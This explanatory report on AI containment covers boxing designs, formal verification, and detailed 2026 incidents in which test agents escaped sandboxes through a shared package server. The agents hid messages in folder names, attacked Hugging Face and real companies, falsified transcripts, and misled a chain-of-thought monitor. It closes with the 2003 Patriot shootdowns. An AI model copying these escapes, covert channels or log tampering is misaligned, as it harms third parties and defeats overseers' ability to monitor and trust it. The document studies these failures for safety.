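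One reason modern AI models are harder to check is the number of possible inputs. Melo and colleagues note that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so it always halts. In principle, a checker could try every input, but even a black-and-white scan of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits.

The other reason is that a proof needs an exact statement of what to prove. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that someone has defined harm. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether insulting or lying to someone counts as harming them, and how likely a harm must be before it matters. Even for medical harm, which seems more concrete, a proof that the scan reader never misses a collapsed lung would require a definition of a collapsed lung in terms of pixels, which radiologists do not have.

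Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems from parts that engineers have already proved safe, or putting a filter on the output. The filter checks each output as it comes and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. It does not need to predict what the model will do next, but someone still has to write the rule it applies.

### Barriers that predict nothing

The theorem concerns prediction, so it does not show that physical barriers fail. A locked room holds a program whether or not anyone can predict what the program would do outside, and a flow-limiting valve on a sedation drip limits the dose whether or not anyone can predict what the program controlling the drip will do. Alfonseca and colleagues reach their conclusion partly by definition, because they do not count a barrier as containment if it stops harmless actions along with harmful ones.

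The reply to this objection is Chalmers's point that a useful box must let something out. Someone then has to decide which outputs to allow, and if the outputs are varied enough, that requires predicting their effects. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) describes boxing, output filters and similar methods as each sacrificing the system's generality, quick verification or an exact guarantee. For a treatment machine, losing some generality is often acceptable. For example, a drip that cannot deliver a lethal dose is still useful, and no one has to judge each dose to know that it is below the limit.

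### A boxed agent with nothing to gain outside

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to design an agent that would have no reason to influence the world outside its box. Their agent, BoMAI, learns by reinforcement, which means that it chooses actions to earn as much of a numerical reward as possible. A very capable agent of this kind would normally do best by seizing control of whatever supplies the reward. Cohen and colleagues remove that incentive with the following arrangement:

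1. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator enters replies and a reward between 0 and 1.
2. The work is divided into episodes, and the agent tries to maximise only its reward in the current episode.
3. The room has one door. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step earns 0.
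4. A new episode starts only when an operator is back in the room and begins it, and the door then locks.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and the agent has earned 0.8 on each of the first six, for a total of 4.8. The agent can reach the outside world only through the operator, and doing so ends the episode. Like Vinge's prisoner, it could still persuade the operator to leave and carry out some scheme, but its total would stay at 4.8 however well the scheme went. If it kept working at the same standard, it would finish with 8.

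However, the agent has to learn how its world works, and it could learn a dangerously wrong theory. The computer stores each reward in its memory. The agent might conclude that its reward is the stored number, which an accomplice could change after the door opens. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits the agent's experience as well as the true one.

Cohen and colleagues therefore give the agent a bias towards theories that need little memory during an episode. A theory that tracks outside events during the episode should need more memory than one in which the outside world stays unchanged until the door opens. They proved that, as this bias becomes stronger, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless theories approaches 1. They also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some of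 the episodes while it is learning.

The safety result depends on several assumptions:

- **A true theory.** The theories that the agent considers include an exactly correct one of its environment, and its ideas about the mentor include the correct one.
- **Memory.** Any sufficiently accurate theory that would give the agent a reason to influence the outside world needs more memory than the true theory.
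- **An untampered computer.** Nobody, including the agent, has altered the machine or the program.
- **A sealed room.** No information leaves while the door is closed.

The first assumption is the least plausible for any system that people could build. The agent would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternative worlds, which Cohen and colleagues call "wildly intractable". A practical version would have to approximate this, and the proof would not automatically apply to the approximation. The memory assumption is also doubtful. The evidence for it is a comparison of ten simulated control tasks, in which agents for larger environments tended to use larger networks. This is very different from comparing a theory of one room with a theory of the world. The computer matters because if an agent could change its own reward from inside the room, it would gain within the episode.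 Cohen and colleagues specify a formally verified operating system and no outside connection.

The sealed room is more plausible, although it is the strangest part of the design. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete shells, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator enters text by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the computer erases its memory and explosives destroy the whole installation. This emergency stop would kill the operator, so it does not put the system in a safe state.

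The proof also covers only what happens eventually, not the early period. For that period, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that before the agent knew enough to make elaborate plans, it would learn that an open door means no more reward.

An agent with no goals outside the room could still do harm by giving wrong answers. It earns its reward by convincing the operator, so a persuasive but mistaken cancer treatment would earn a high reward and could later hurt patients. Cohen and colleagues suggest having a team of operators use later episodes to look for faults in earlier answers. They also consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. They think the threat would be weak because the operator could defeat it by doing nothing after leaving the room.

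In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) remove the incentive for oracles in a different way. Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. In a small, random share of cases, the system hides the answer, waits for the real outcome and scores the prediction automatically. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0 before anyone reads its answer. It therefore gains nothing by manipulating readers, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

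A test of this design used a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, where publishing a prediction affected the profit. For example, a company that would have made a profit of 6 without a published prediction made 7.8 when the network publicly predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. The design works only for questions that an automatic system can score. Doctors who wanted an oracle to predict whether a treatment works would have to test the treatment whenever the system hid the prediction.

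### Proving that the boundary holds

The sealed room depends on software that the agent cannot subvert. The undecidability theorem is less of an obstacle here because engineers choose the boundary software and can keep it simple enough to verify. *Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification for every input the specification covers, whereas a test covers only the inputs that someone tries.

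Formally verifying software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the AI model Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, the proofs cover 239 specified ways of calling the libraries with inputs under 64 megabytes. They rule out crashes and memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it should not. Attackers often use memory-safety errors to take over a program, so proofs like these could close a common way through a software boundary.

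The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*), but nobody has to read them. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if the AI that wrote the proof makes things up. A gatekeeper can therefore accept work from an AI that it does not trust. In *proof-carrying code*, which Hasan's result favours, whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it obeys the rules. The hospital's checker could then accept the third drip program if it came with a proof that 2 + 2 is not 5, but it would still reject the fourth until someone proved Goldbach's conjecture.

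*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) emphasises that a proof is only as good as its specification and its model of the machine. The guarantees for the 123 libraries apply to a modelled processor and operating system. A proof that a program cannot crash also does not rule out that it leaks information through how long its operations take.

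## AI models that left test environments in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI models under test had broken into the computers of outside organisations. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment that the company had tried to seal. Anthropic's Claude models could already reach the internet, because a partner's test environment had an open connection that neither Anthropic nor the partner knew about.

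Both companies were measuring how well their models could hack. They do this before a release to learn which safeguards a model needs. They run the tests without the safeguards that customers get, because those would hide part of the model's ability, so containment during the tests depends mostly on the test environment.

### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve secret text, called a *flag*, as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in its own sandbox, with no internet access.

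The agents still had to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes reach one internal service. This service, a copy of the program Artifactory, supplied software packages so that agents never had to contact public package sites. It could reach both the internet and many sandboxes, and many agents used the same login for it.

In May, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach and left a note on the package server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. According to OpenAI, the agents did not have to hack the server, because they already had permission to write to it. The server had become a covert channel, much like the shared file in Lampson's first example.

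OpenAI's staff had three warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

| Date | What staff learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the server in this way through June |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board and as a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
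| 5 July | The server had crashed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it without the shared login and blocked the known flaws |

OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The repairs had fixed the flaws that responders knew about, but the rebuilt server still stood between the sandboxes and the internet and had other flaws. Agents reached the internet through it just after midnight on 8 July, and later that day they built a new message board by hiding messages in folder names. Responders to the June alert had identified the earlier board, but OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood that it existed or why it mattered.

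On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access keys already exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day, agents got Hugging Face's servers to disclose secret data and then to run the agents' commands. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal OpenAI research model, trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, did most of this, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

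Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its systems, and by 20 July both companies' investigations had found the same stolen keys.

### Where the response failed

The timing condition requires people to stop a system before the harm becomes irreversible. Suppose the harm became irreversible when Hugging Face's servers first disclosed secret data, about 76 hours after agents regained internet access on 8 July. OpenAI's alert came about 276 hours after the agents regained access, and responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later. The response took more than three and a half times the available time, and nearly all of the delay was in detection.

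By 19 July the agents were attacking OpenAI itself. In the five and a half hours between the alert and when responders began stopping the runs, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets and took control of an underlying server.

The earlier warnings had failed for other reasons. In June, detection worked but the decision was wrong. In early July, staff detected the problem and stopped the compromised server, but OpenAI then restarted the tests with a design that still depended on one shared service.

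Since the incident, OpenAI has extended its automatic monitoring of agents' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI claims that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this claim with hindsight, about monitoring that it revised after the incident. An earlier alert had also reached staff who let the run continue, so the rule about pausing may matter more than the faster alarm.

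Stopping the tests hurt nobody, so being off was a safe state, but it did not undo what the agents had already done. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator control. Babcock and colleagues require researchers to restore a container to a clean state after each test, which is meant to prevent agents from using what earlier ones left behind.

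### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Among 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

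Many agents were given tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's evaluations, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which gave them the answer to every task. But in their reasoning, they assumed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated without being caught and without leaving the sandbox.

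OpenAI put more weight on a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for the solutions online. On either account, the agents were pursuing a good score rather than escape for its own sake, like Babcock and colleagues' hypothetical AI that breaks out of a video game to raise its score. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but justified it as useful to the other agents, so they had not simply misunderstood the rules. One agent coordinated hundreds of others, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks because the results would help the group. Testers who estimate the danger from one agent working alone would miss the effects of this cooperation.

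The agents also tried to falsify the records of their work. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) contained commands other than the ones that had run. Wijk and colleagues found only small trials, but could not rule out that they had missed more skilful tampering. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the two groups meant different records.

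The investigation had other limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. Nearly all their data came from 7 July onwards. Their agreed scope excluded the message boards of May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. They had no access to the main model, so they could not rerun it under different conditions.

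OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report, but the researchers stated that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The researchers also wrote that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgements in drafting. The counts of agents and messages are fairly solid, but the investigation provides little basis for judging OpenAI's management.

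### The boundary that nobody had closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude entered real organisations' systems, and Anthropic later found a fourth. All four happened in environments built by one partner, which Anthropic named as the security company Irregular. Claude's task was again to capture a flag, this time from a fictional organisation. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the instructions wrongly stated that Claude had no internet access. They also did not specify which systems were off limits.

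| Model | What it did | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information | The run used up its allotted budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted an account | The company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it | PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour |
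| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model stopped after concluding that the target was real |

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular intervened in any of these runs, because nobody knew there was a problem. The earliest incident took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. In that run, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, which left the task impossible, and it issued a command to abort. The command failed because of a fault in the software running the test. Between then and the end of the run, the model tried to give up seven more times and also broke into the third party's machine.

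Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the fourth incident. Its second covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and, according to Anthropic, no others of similar or greater severity. This is good evidence against a large number of blatant break-ins, but weaker evidence about subtle ones, because a transcript had to show recognisable signs of internet access and a Claude model then had to judge it correctly.

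### How Anthropic revised its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The *harness* is the software that runs a model during a test. By this account, Claude was wrong about its surroundings because the testers had told it something false. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and at one point it reasoned that the date 2026 on the systems it reached proved they were staged.

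In September, Anthropic concluded that this explanation had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It identified two faults in the models' behaviour: *biased reasoning*, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and *recklessness*, or pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

The evidence against Mythos 5 came partly from replaying its run. When researchers showed separate copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the earlier steps, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then mentioned possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had acted only because it wrongly believed the internet wasn't real, weakening that belief should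 have changed its actions more.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. In reruns, the model acted against the real target about 69% of the time. A record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A banner forbidding unauthorised access cut it to 23%, and the remaining actions were mostly reading pages and data. A direct instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero. For this model, a sentence defining the limits of the exercise might have prevented the attack.

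In July, Anthropic reported that its internal research model, then its newest, stopped once it recognised a real target. In the new analysis, researchers reran the model from that moment and it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so the original outcome was probably lucky.

These conclusions come from Anthropic's study of its own models. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR had apparently published no findings by 6 December 2026.

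### Replications and the misled monitor

Anthropic then built simulated tasks that models could not solve within the permitted limits, to see how often they would repeat the behaviour. In the version modelled on capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

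That is an improvement, but a safeguard that fails in three out of ten trials still needs strong barriers around it. The rates are also hard to apply to the real world, because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. They might be more careful with real systems, or they might persuade themselves that those are simulated too, as Mythos 5 did.

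Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the original incidents. The new monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught such behaviour. But another monitor, which reads a model's chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. An agent's reasoning gives a monitor information about the agent's plans, but it can also mislead it. Checking network traffic separately would avoid this weakness, because a connection to a real server looks the same whatever the agent has written about it.

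### Why several barriers can fail together

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence in these tests, the configuration of the environment. The usual remedy is to add layers, but how much this helps depends on whether the layers fail independently.

Suppose a laboratory has three barriers, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is

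**1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000**

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. It happens in a tenth of one attempt in 100, so its probability is

**1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000**

The chance of the barriers failing separately at the same time adds less than one in a million, so the total risk is still about 1 in 1,000. The shared cause makes failure roughly a thousand times more likely than in the first calculation. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness would barely change the risk, but cutting the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce it to about 1 in 10,000.

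OpenAI's package server was a shared cause of this kind. OpenAI had separated the agents from one another and from the internet, but both separations depended on this server. Its software was not designed to keep users' activity apart, so agents could leave messages for one another. Previously unknown flaws in the same software also let them reach the internet. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet directly. The agent then connected through the package server, which had its own internet connection.

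The Claude incidents also had a shared cause, which was the testers' mistaken belief that the environment was sealed. Because of it, they left the connection open and told the model that it had no internet access. The false statement made it easier for the model to reason that real systems were simulated, and that reasoning would later have misled the monitor. This one error weakened the sealed environment, the model's caution and the monitor, which would have appeared as three barriers on a list of safeguards.

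Even the more pessimistic calculation may underestimate the risk when testing capable agents. It treats each failure as random, like a valve that sometimes sticks, whereas an agent may search for a weak point and try again. If 1,000 agents each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of getting out, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. But the chances are not always independent. At OpenAI, an agent that found a way out could then post it for the others, and a connection left open by mistake is open in every run.

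Both companies are trying to make their barriers independent of one another. Their new measures address different causes of failure, which matters more than the number of measures. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with independent network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding infrastructure. Anthropic has asked its outside testers to verify before every evaluation that there is no internet connection, confirm that the task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and run a monitor that can end the test. It also wants the model to try to escape before the test, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

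### Security failures or alignment failures

Anthropic's change of mind reflects a wider dispute about what went wrong. The incidents can be seen as a security failure because a sealed environment would have prevented the damage whatever the models were inclined to do. Anthropic still believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The testers had also asked the models to hack something and removed the safeguards that would normally restrain them, so the hacking is unsurprising.

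In the simulated tasks, however, Mythos 5 and the newer models faced the same kind of environment, yet their rates of severely harmful behaviour were about 80% and 30% respectively, a difference that a poor boundary cannot explain. Britain's AI Security Institute had also deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, so no barrier had failed there. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported Anthropic's later finding that the model had shown severe overreach and dishonesty in that test, using fake identities to submit malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One can still question the decision to connect such a model to the internet, but the model's conduct was a separate problem.

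OpenAI treated its incident as both kinds of failure. It described the agents' behaviour as misaligned, but also as an outlier that arose from an unusual combination of impossible tasks, long-running agents and messages between them. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from OpenAI's commercial products reduced attacks on outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) approved of OpenAI's practical repairs but criticised its lack of reflection on its decisions, its safety culture and its approach to alignment. The June decision to let the run continue supports part of that criticism, because a better sandbox or model would not have corrected that decision.

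The two explanations are difficult to separate because a security flaw can produce an alignment problem. OpenAI trained its internal research model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the package server. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their environment, and that agents probed those limits increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the model. The security flaws in the training environment thus helped produce an agent that looked for gaps when it was tested.

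Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated outside systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave as much. The experiment suggests that flawed training environments can make a model harder to contain, although Anthropic does not consider them the only cause of its incidents.

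Either successful containment or successful alignment would have prevented these incidents, as in Barrett and Baum's fault tree. But the same faulty environment can both train an agent to cheat and give it a way out, so a developer cannot calculate the chance of both safeguards failing by multiplying their separate probabilities of failure.

### Reporting duties and the European inquiries

Laws that require AI developers to report incidents mostly set their thresholds by the harm done. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law covers four kinds of incident:

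- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm. The law defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
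- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI and Anthropic reported no injuries, so the deception clause is the most plausible fit. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records to fool an automatic scorer, but lawyers could dispute whether that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. Agents can therefore take over another company's servers without clearly triggering a duty to report it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows the Californian model but sets a shorter general deadline of 72 hours, which applies only to incidents that meet the reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed its incident publicly two days after its own alert, within both deadlines, but by then it had missed or misjudged warnings for almost two months.

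The European Union can investigate developers without waiting for their reports. Its AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce certain risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the break-ins. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

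Those doubts arise because the Act exempts research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter argued that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. They expected formal proceedings in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies.

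## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed all three people aboard. Unlike the AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which did harm after leaving their intended environments, the Patriots were watching for missiles where their commanders wanted them, and the soldiers at the controls could stop them. Their software followed rules written by programmers and used no machine learning. The case matters for AI because the Patriot's automatic mode relied on a human with a veto, a safeguard that people often propose for AI weapons.

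### How a Patriot battery fires

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers sit at radar screens. When the radar detects an object, software classifies it by its flight path and other characteristics and displays a symbol for an aircraft or a type of missile. The software also uses *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. The lack of a reply counts as evidence that the object is hostile, although it can also mean that a friendly aircraft's transponder is broken.

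Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with air-defence systems, explained in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode holds its fire until an operator authorises a launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight, but automatic mode gives them few other ways to influence an engagement.

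Engineers had adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where far more air traffic can be confused with a missile. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraqi Scud missiles flew too fast for people to control each step of an engagement. Hawley warned in 1992 that the Army would run into trouble if it kept relying on this mode, but he persuaded nobody.

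In 2003, Patriot units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. These limits on permitted targets should have protected friendly aircraft, but they depended on the software classifying targets correctly. Once an aircraft appeared on the screen as a missile, the rules allowed the crew to shoot at it.

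### The Tornado

At 2:48 in the morning on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning from Iraq and had just begun descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed the plane as an anti-radiation missile coming at them. The crew checked for an identification friend or foe (IFF) reply, received none and fired. Their missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

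US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF's board of inquiry looked more widely, and its findings, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), show how many safeguards failed.

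| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado fitted them |
| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display |
| Unencrypted IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Information from headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery |
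| Procedures for aircraft without IFF | The Tornado's crew did not know that they needed them |
| The Patriot crew's judgement | Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms |

These safeguards were not independent. The board thought the missing communications equipment might have made it harder for the battery to get the unencrypted codes. It counted the lack of those codes as a contributory factor, but having them would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

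The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the advocacy group ARI, gives less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The board's figure is more credible because the board had access to witness statements and the wreckage. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

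### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the software in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so a battery could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier from a mission over central Iraq. According to Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery also reported a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery's own position. Each report made the others seem more reliable, but the two batteries used the same type of equipment, so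 a common-cause failure could have misled both.

An officer at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. His order removed the interlock, and the battery fired automatically. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) reported that the crew could have opened a display showing whether the object was flying at the speed of an aircraft or a missile. The interceptors launched before anyone had checked, and killed White, who was 30 and had three children.

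The accounts conflict on important points. Central Command's summary said that the launch was ordered, not accidental, and that operators had mistaken White's aircraft for a missile, whereas Hawley believes that radar interference created a track where there was no missile and that the interceptor then found the F/A-18 with its own seeker. Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with the battalion and relied partly on unnamed Army sources, wrote that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, which makes the disagreement hard to resolve.

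The human veto did work in two other cases. According to Riggs, another battery about 100 miles to the south had orders to fire at a second "missile", which was the F/A-18 flying with White. Its officers had more time, so they examined the flight data and held their fire. The next day, officers at the battery that had killed White saw 15 missile symbols at once while they were out of contact with the command centre. They had authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the display and did not fire.

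### Automation bias

Automation bias takes the form of *errors of omission*, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or *errors of commission*, in which they act on a wrong output, as the Patriot crews did. A reliable machine can make the problem worse, because people who have seen it give hundreds of correct answers have less reason to check the next one.

Supervising an automated weapon is also tedious. Major General Michael Vane, who asked the Army's researchers to study the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are poor at staying alert for long periods when nothing happens and respond slowly when they suddenly have to take control. He writes that the requirement for human control of such weapons has sometimes meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

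Trusting the software was particularly risky in Iraq because there were so many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the 30-day campaign, compared with nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. Suppose the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 2,000 for a missile. It would have classified 99.95% of friendly flights correctly but still produced about 20 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so more than two-thirds of the missile symbols would have been false.

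The true share was probably higher, since Riggs reported hundreds of false tracks. Before the invasion, he saw soldiers at one command post prepare for an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The "missile" was a Navy F/A-18. An internal Army report said that a battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the war, but nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Crews did not fire on most of these tracks, so their judgement was often good. But even crews who correctly reject 99% of false alarms will probably make at least one mistake in several hundred.

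"Bias" may be the wrong word for what the Patriot crews did, since they had followed their training. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that if an army's procedures tell soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior officers rather than with the operator's psychology. Ding (2024) goes further, arguing that the way developers built systems like this one "set end-users up to fail".

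Kahn and colleagues also ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft for seven or ten seconds and had to identify each as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

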